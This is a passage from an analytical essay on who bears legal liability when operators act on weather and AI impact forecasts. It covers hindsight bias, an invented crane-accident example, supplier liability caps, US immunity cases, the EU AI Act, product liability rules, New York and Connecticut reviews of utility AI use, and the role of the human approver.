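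The three courts applied very different standards. Hand asked what a prudent owner would have provided, regardless of the custom of the trade. The Oregon jury had to decide whether PacifiCorp had acted reasonably, and whether its conduct amounted to gross negligence. The Queensland property owners had to meet the much harder test of section 36. If section 36 had protected PacifiCorp's managers, they could have argued that some competent utilities would have kept the power on that night.

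### Judging a decision after the disaster

A court reviewing a decision already knows that the barges sank, the city flooded or the town burned. People who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias is especially misleading when the forecast was a probability. An operator that rightly ignores a 2% chance of disaster 50 times will face one disaster on average, and the court will see only that one.

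The best protection against hindsight is evidence of what other people did before they knew how the weather would turn out. Hand had such evidence in the four tows that sheltered at the Breakwater, and he remarked that courts seldom have it. Their masters had seen much the same weather as the *Hooper*'s master, had also received a mild forecast, and chose to lose time to be safe. The two Oregon utilities that cut power provide similar evidence against PacifiCorp. It is weaker because they had different lines, trees and customers, and a shutoff that was sensible for one utility might have been dangerous for another. A fair comparison would also include any utility on the call that kept its power on and had no fires.

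Testimony given after the event is less reliable. Blosser told the Oregon jury that he regretted the call, because "we had a chance to prevent it", KGW reported. His regret does not show how likely the fires had seemed at eight o'clock that evening. Hand noticed a similar problem in the testimony of the master of the *Hooper*, who said he would have turned back if he had received the evening report. Hand gave this answer less weight because the lawyer's question had wrongly described the report as a "storm warning".

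Even Hand judged partly in hindsight when he wrote that masters who took shelter would have been "amply vindicated by what followed". Under the cost–loss rule, they would have been equally right if the night had stayed calm.

A lower legal standard such as section 36 also helps protect authorities from being judged in hindsight, because the judge must ask whether any competent authority could have made the same choice. But it protects authorities that handled their forecasts badly too. Property owners then pay for the mistake, and the authority has less reason to improve its procedures.

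The courts' evidence is one-sided in another way. A disaster that follows inaction can produce thousands of claims, while an unnecessary shutoff or release of water causes many smaller losses that few people sue over. Unless a regulator examines false alarms as well, this imbalance adds to the pressure on operators to act too readily.

An operator can make a fair review more likely by recording the forecast it had, the threshold it applied, the harm it expected from acting, and why it acted or waited. If PacifiCorp's managers had written down at nine o'clock that a shutoff would endanger more people than it protected, along with the figures behind that judgment, the jury could have tested their reasoning against what the managers knew at the time. That record would have been their best defence if their reasoning was sound, though it might also have exposed a mistake.

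## Who is responsible when a trusted forecast is wrong

Courts can hold an operator liable for neglecting a forecast, as one did with the owner of the *T.J. Hooper*. An operator that follows a badly wrong forecast can try to recover its loss from the suppliers, which may include the vendor of the impact model, the developer of the weather model and a public weather service. In practice the operator recovers little, because contracts protect the companies and legal immunity protects the public services.

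### A $25 million crane accident

In an invented example, an American container terminal pays a vendor $60,000 a year for a daily estimate of the chance that wind will damage a crane. The vendor takes a machine-learned forecast from Google, corrects it for local conditions and runs it through its own impact model. The terminal stops work when the estimate reaches 10%. One morning it is 4%, so the duty manager keeps the cranes running. A gust then pushes a crane along the quay and into a ship. The crane costs $12m to replace, the ship needs $8m of repairs and the terminal loses $5m of business.

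Suppose the vendor's contract caps its liability at one year's fees. The terminal's insurance covers the crane and damage to ships, with deductibles that total $1.5m, but does not cover lost business.

| Who pays | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The terminal's insurers | $18,500,000 | Damage to the crane and the ship, above the deductibles |
| The terminal | $6,440,000 | Deductibles and lost business, less $60,000 from the vendor |
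| The vendor | $59,500 | One year's fees, less $500 from Google |
| Google | $500 | The cap in its terms of use |
| Public weather services | $0 | Disclaimers and immunity |

The suppliers together pay 0.24% of the loss, and only if the terminal proves that the vendor was at fault and the vendor proves the same of Google. The insurers can take over the terminal's claim against the vendor, but the cap still applies. They will probably raise the premium, and the terminal will pass on what it can to the shipping companies that use it.

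The shipowner never signed the vendor's contract, so the cap does not bind it. The owner could sue the vendor directly for negligence, but would have to show that the vendor owed a duty of care to ships it had no dealings with, and that the estimate was careless.

Carelessness is hard to show because damaging wind should come on about one in 25 of the days given a 4% estimate, even when the forecasts are well calibrated. The shipowner would need the vendor's record on many similar days, and even that might not be enough. Suppose the vendor had given a 4% estimate on 100 days and damaging wind came on eight of them instead of the expected four. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, there would be eight or more such days about one time in twenty by chance.

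### What the suppliers' terms provide

Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025) let a company use the forecasts for any internal purpose and build services on them. The user accepts all the risk. Google limits its total liability to $500, even for its own negligence, and can change or withdraw the data when it chooses. If someone sues Google over a vendor's service, the vendor must cover Google's costs, except to the extent that Google's own breach, negligence or wilful misconduct caused them.

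A vendor that shares such a service must also attach a notice that the data is "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use", so the crane operator may be paying for a forecast based mainly on data that carries this warning. Google separately tells users never to rely on its WeatherNext models as their only source and to defer to official warnings. If a terminal had relied only on WeatherNext before an accident, the shipowner's lawyers would quote that advice against it.

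These terms cover Google's data feed. A company that runs WeatherNext on Google Cloud is subject to the cloud service's terms instead. A company that downloads the published models and runs them itself gets the code under an open licence that also disclaims liability. Because it produces its own forecasts, it has no forecast supplier to hold responsible for errors.

ECMWF's *Use of data accessed via this service* excludes all liability for errors in its open data and for any loss from using them. ECMWF's terms of use also cover its machine-learned forecasts. A user with a complaint must go to arbitration in London, and ECMWF keeps the immunities that its member states gave it as an international organisation.

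Paying customers did slightly better under ECMWF's *Licence Agreement for the Supply of European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2017), a template that ECMWF may since have replaced. It capped the seller's liability at the fees the customer had paid and excluded lost profit, but did not limit liability for death or injury caused by negligence. It also reduced the fees if the forecasts were unavailable for more than 48 hours through the seller's fault. Customers who built a service on the forecasts were fully responsible for that service.

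Commercial vendors use similar clauses. The Weather Company's *Weather Data Service Trial Evaluation Terms*, last updated in April 2025, generally cap each side's liability at $5,000 and forbid customers from using the data in live operations. These terms apply only to a 30-day trial, and a large utility that buys the full service may be able to negotiate better ones.

The caps make commercial sense. The vendor in the example would need more than 400 years of fees to pay for one accident, so unlimited liability would multiply its price or drive it out of business. The terminal's operator also knows far better than Google what its cranes are worth and how near the ships lie, so it can buy suitable insurance. But only the supplier can repair the model, and a $500 cap gives it almost no financial reason to do so, apart from its reputation. An operator could ask for protection that costs a vendor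 less than unlimited liability, such as notice before each model change, a stored copy of every forecast, and a refund if the season's probabilities are badly calibrated.

### Why the US government rarely pays

Nobody can sue the United States for damages without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence by federal employees, but its discretionary function exception excludes decisions that involve a judgement about policy.

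The leading case on weather forecasts is *Brown v. United States* (1986). In November 1980, four fishermen from two Massachusetts lobster boats died on Georges Bank in a storm that the forecast had missed. A government weather buoy on the bank had a faulty wind sensor. The trial judge found the government negligent for failing to repair it and awarded the families about $1.25 million. The federal appeals court in Boston reversed the award, reasoning that the government must decide how much money and equipment to devote to forecasting, and that the discretionary function exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act keeps courts from second-guessing such choices.

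The same reasoning would probably cover the National Weather Service's decisions about when to adopt a machine-learned model, how long to test it and whether to keep running a physics-based model alongside it. A second exception bars claims that arise from misrepresentation. A federal appeals court applied it in *National Manufacturing Co. v. United States* (1954) against businesses that blamed misleading official reports for their losses in the Kansas City flood of 1951.

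The protection has limits. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a vaccine case, the Supreme Court held that the discretionary function exception does not cover an employee who breaks a specific mandatory rule, because the rule leaves the employee no choice. The government can also be liable when its staff fail to pass on known weather conditions. In *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines* (1967), it had to pay for a crash because air traffic controllers had not told the pilot that visibility at a New York airport had fallen. A forecaster who skipped a required warning procedure would thus be more exposed to liability than one who followed the procedure and trusted a poor model.

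A public forecaster that had to pay for each storm it missed might warn constantly or publish less. Immunity avoids that but leaves the fishermen's families with nothing. It is also broader than the protection that saved Seqwater in Queensland, where a court could still ask whether any competent authority would have acted the same way.

### Does the EU AI Act cover weather forecasts?

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how they are used. Its high-risk category includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027.

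The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An explanatory recital describes safety components more narrowly, as those that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the system to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. The text does not mention weather forecasts, so their status depends on what the supplier intends them for and how an operator uses them.

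| Machine-learned system | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Global weather forecast for general use | Not high-risk | Its developer does not intend it as a safety component |
| Demand forecast for scheduling power stations | Uncertain | The grid needs it for ordinary operation, but a bad error can contribute to blackouts |
| Model that recommends cutting power to prevent fires | High-risk | Its purpose is to protect people and property |
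| Forecast for closing a port | Not high-risk | The list leaves out ports |
| Model for pricing home insurance | Not high-risk | The list covers only life and health insurance |

No court has yet ruled on these interpretations of the text. A supplier may also argue that its system only does preparatory work for a human decision and poses no significant risk. The Act exempts such systems if the supplier documents its assessment. A safety device built into a port crane could come under EU machinery rules, but a wind forecast the port buys as data is not part of the crane.

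If a system is high-risk, most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops it or puts its name on it. The provider must manage the risks, check the training data, document the system, state its accuracy and make it record events automatically. It must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

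The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both provider and deployer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is short for forecasts, because the log of a disputed shutoff could be deleted before anyone files a claim. Oregon's courts are still dealing with a decision from 2020.

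A utility may also become a provider without meaning to. If it turns a general-purpose weather forecast into a tool for ordering shutoffs, it has changed the forecast's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties for that tool. It will then need technical details from the original developer. The Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing to provide these details, but exempts most suppliers that offer their components free under an open-source licence.

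The Act does little for a household that loses power. People affected by many other high-risk systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision, but the Act excludes infrastructure from that right. It also exempts infrastructure from the rule that public bodies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. Regulators can fine companies that break the rules, but the fines don't compensate anyone.

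### New product liability rules

Compensation comes instead from national law and from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows it is likely. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape this liability, so a $500 cap would not limit such a claim.

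However, the directive covers only individuals, and only for death, injury and damage to private property. It does not cover lost income on its own or damage to property used exclusively for business. If the crane accident happened in Rotterdam, the terminal and the shipowner would get nothing under these rules, but a sailor injured by the crane could make a claim. So could a homeowner whose house burned down because a defective model had kept a power line on.

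Both would face an argument about what the product was. The directive's recitals treat software as a product, but not information. A weather model is software, but a file of predicted wind speeds looks more like information. The directive does cover a digital service that a product depends on, and gives the traffic data in a navigation system as an example. A weather feed that an impact model can't work without might be comparable, if the model's manufacturer controls the feed. A developer that only publishes forecasts has a stronger case that the rules don't apply to it.

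A missed storm also isn't necessarily a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a forecast to be right every time. The sailor would have a better case if the vendor had released an update that made the estimates worse, because a manufacturer remains responsible for defects its own updates introduce.

### What New York and Connecticut want to know

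People can argue about fault only if they know the operator was using AI. On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the growing uses. Outage modelling often starts from a weather forecast, so the reports should include some of the impact models discussed here.

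The order covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). The Commission wants to know how utilities use AI and which types, such as machine learning or generative AI, so it can decide what rules it needs. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service called a possible failure or misconfiguration of these systems "a new risk category". The utilities had 60 days to file their first reports, which put the deadline in mid-November if the count began with the vote. National Grid promised to provide the inventory. The first filings appear to have drawn no press coverage.

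An inventory would list a utility's outage model but might not show that the model's weather data comes from a machine-learned forecast, particularly if the utility buys the data from a vendor that doesn't disclose its sources. The Commission could get this information by asking which weather model each impact model relies on.

In October 2026 Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review. They cited statements by the energy companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools, according to Keller (2026), *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*. They requested a description of each AI system, its level of human oversight, the rules that govern its use and information about outside vendors, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*.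 This is more detail than New York's order is known to require. The information would come close to showing who holds the decision rights, though so far it has only been requested.

### What a decision record must hold

To find out why cranes kept working on a particular morning, a reviewer needs a record made at the time, even if the inventory is complete. For the accident in the example, that record might contain the following.

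| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weather model, version and run | WeatherNext 2, midnight run |
| Forecast as issued | Every ensemble member's wind at the quay |
| Later steps and their versions | Vendor's local correction 3.1, crane model 5.0 |
| Chance of damage without and with the correction | 12%, then 4% |
| Threshold and who set it | 10%, set by the operations director in January |
| Other information available | Official forecast, with no wind warning |
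| Decision, name and time | Keep working, duty manager, 6:40 a.m. |
| Override and reason | None |

The fourth row shows that without the vendor's correction, the estimate would have been above the threshold and the cranes would have stopped. The reviewer can then ask whether the correction was reasonable. Perhaps it lowered the estimate because the quay is sheltered from the usual westerly wind, but this gust came from the north. If the record held only the final 4%, Google's model would look just as likely to be at fault as the correction.

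Running the model again afterwards is a poor substitute for a record of the original forecast. In *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, Dvorackova (2026) says AI systems are hard to reproduce because models can give different results each time, and because of the data, settings and policies around them. A weather ensemble has all these problems. ECMWF's AIFS ENS adds random noise to each run, its developers replace it with new versions, and the vendor may have since retrained the correction it applies to the forecast.

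The forecast may also disappear. ECMWF keeps its real-time machine-learned forecasts on its open data platform for up to four days. Its archive goes back further, to February 2024 for the single forecast and July 2025 for the ensemble, and labels each forecast with the model that made it. But the archive can't contain the corrections a vendor made to a forecast or the threshold at which a port terminal acted on it.

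Contracts can make the gap worse. The Weather Company requires customers to delete all copies of its trial data within five business days of the trial ending. A utility that tested the service against its current forecast would then lose the evidence behind its choice of model. Google also requires users to delete real-time data if it terminates their access, but an open licence lets them keep forecasts for times that have already passed.

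Forecast records need little storage. A 50-member, 15-day forecast of three quantities at one place, in six-hour steps, contains 50 × 61 × 3 = 9,150 numbers. At four bytes per number and four forecasts a day, a year's record takes up about 53 megabytes. A utility with thousands of locations would need more, but it could save space by keeping full records only for days near its threshold and a sample of ordinary days to check calibration.

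But many utilities may lack such records. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". That is one person's opinion about AI in utilities generally, and no survey of forecast records supports or contradicts it. PG&E's report on its January 2025 shutoff was nearly such a record, but it didn't give the exact reason for including Lamont 1104. New York's reports would be more useful if the Commission picked one past decision at each utility and asked for its complete record.

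### Does the human approver only absorb the blame?

Nearly every rule in this area relies on a person who can overrule the AI. The *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), an Idaho National Laboratory guide to AI for utilities, treats AI as an assistant to human judgement and advises matching safeguards to the consequences of a failure. The AI Act also requires human oversight.

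Critics reply that this person may be there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compared people in this position to the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. After an accident, people blame the nearest human, who may have had little control over the automated system, and the system keeps its reputation. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, so a nominal human check can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable.

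The duty manager at the terminal fits this description. The manager saw a single figure of 4%, well below a threshold someone else had set, and an official forecast with no wind warning. Stopping the cranes would have cost money, and the manager would have had no justification to record. PJM's dispatchers were in a similar position during Winter Storm Elliott, when they had to rely on owners' reports about power stations that were about to fail.

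Other approvers make real decisions. Philippe Papin gave only partial weight to the DeepMind model's early track for Hurricane Melissa. He had independent evidence from an aircraft, knew enough to interpret it, and did not need to ask permission. PG&E's Officer-in-Charge also has live observations, and several hours in which to cancel a shutoff.

An organisation can check which kind of approver it has. It can start by working out how long the approver has for each decision, since someone who must approve 30 recommendations in an hour has two minutes for each. It can then look at the days when an independent forecast disagreed with the recommendation, and see whether the approver noticed, asked questions and sometimes chose differently. This is more useful than counting overrides, because a person who accepts all 200 recommendations in a season may have received 200 good ones. The organisation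 should also look at what happened to people who overrode the model and were wrong.

If the approver's name were removed, an injured party would face a vendor with a liability cap, a public service with immunity and a company with no named decision-maker. Naming a person needn't ruin them financially, because the law usually makes the employer pay for an employee's negligence, as it did in the trial judgment over Wivenhoe, but it can still end their career. It is fairer to name whoever made each decision, including the people who chose the model and set the threshold months earlier. Before disciplining the duty manager, the terminal would then have to ask who accepted a correction that cut the estimate from 12% to 4%, and why the manager saw only the second number.
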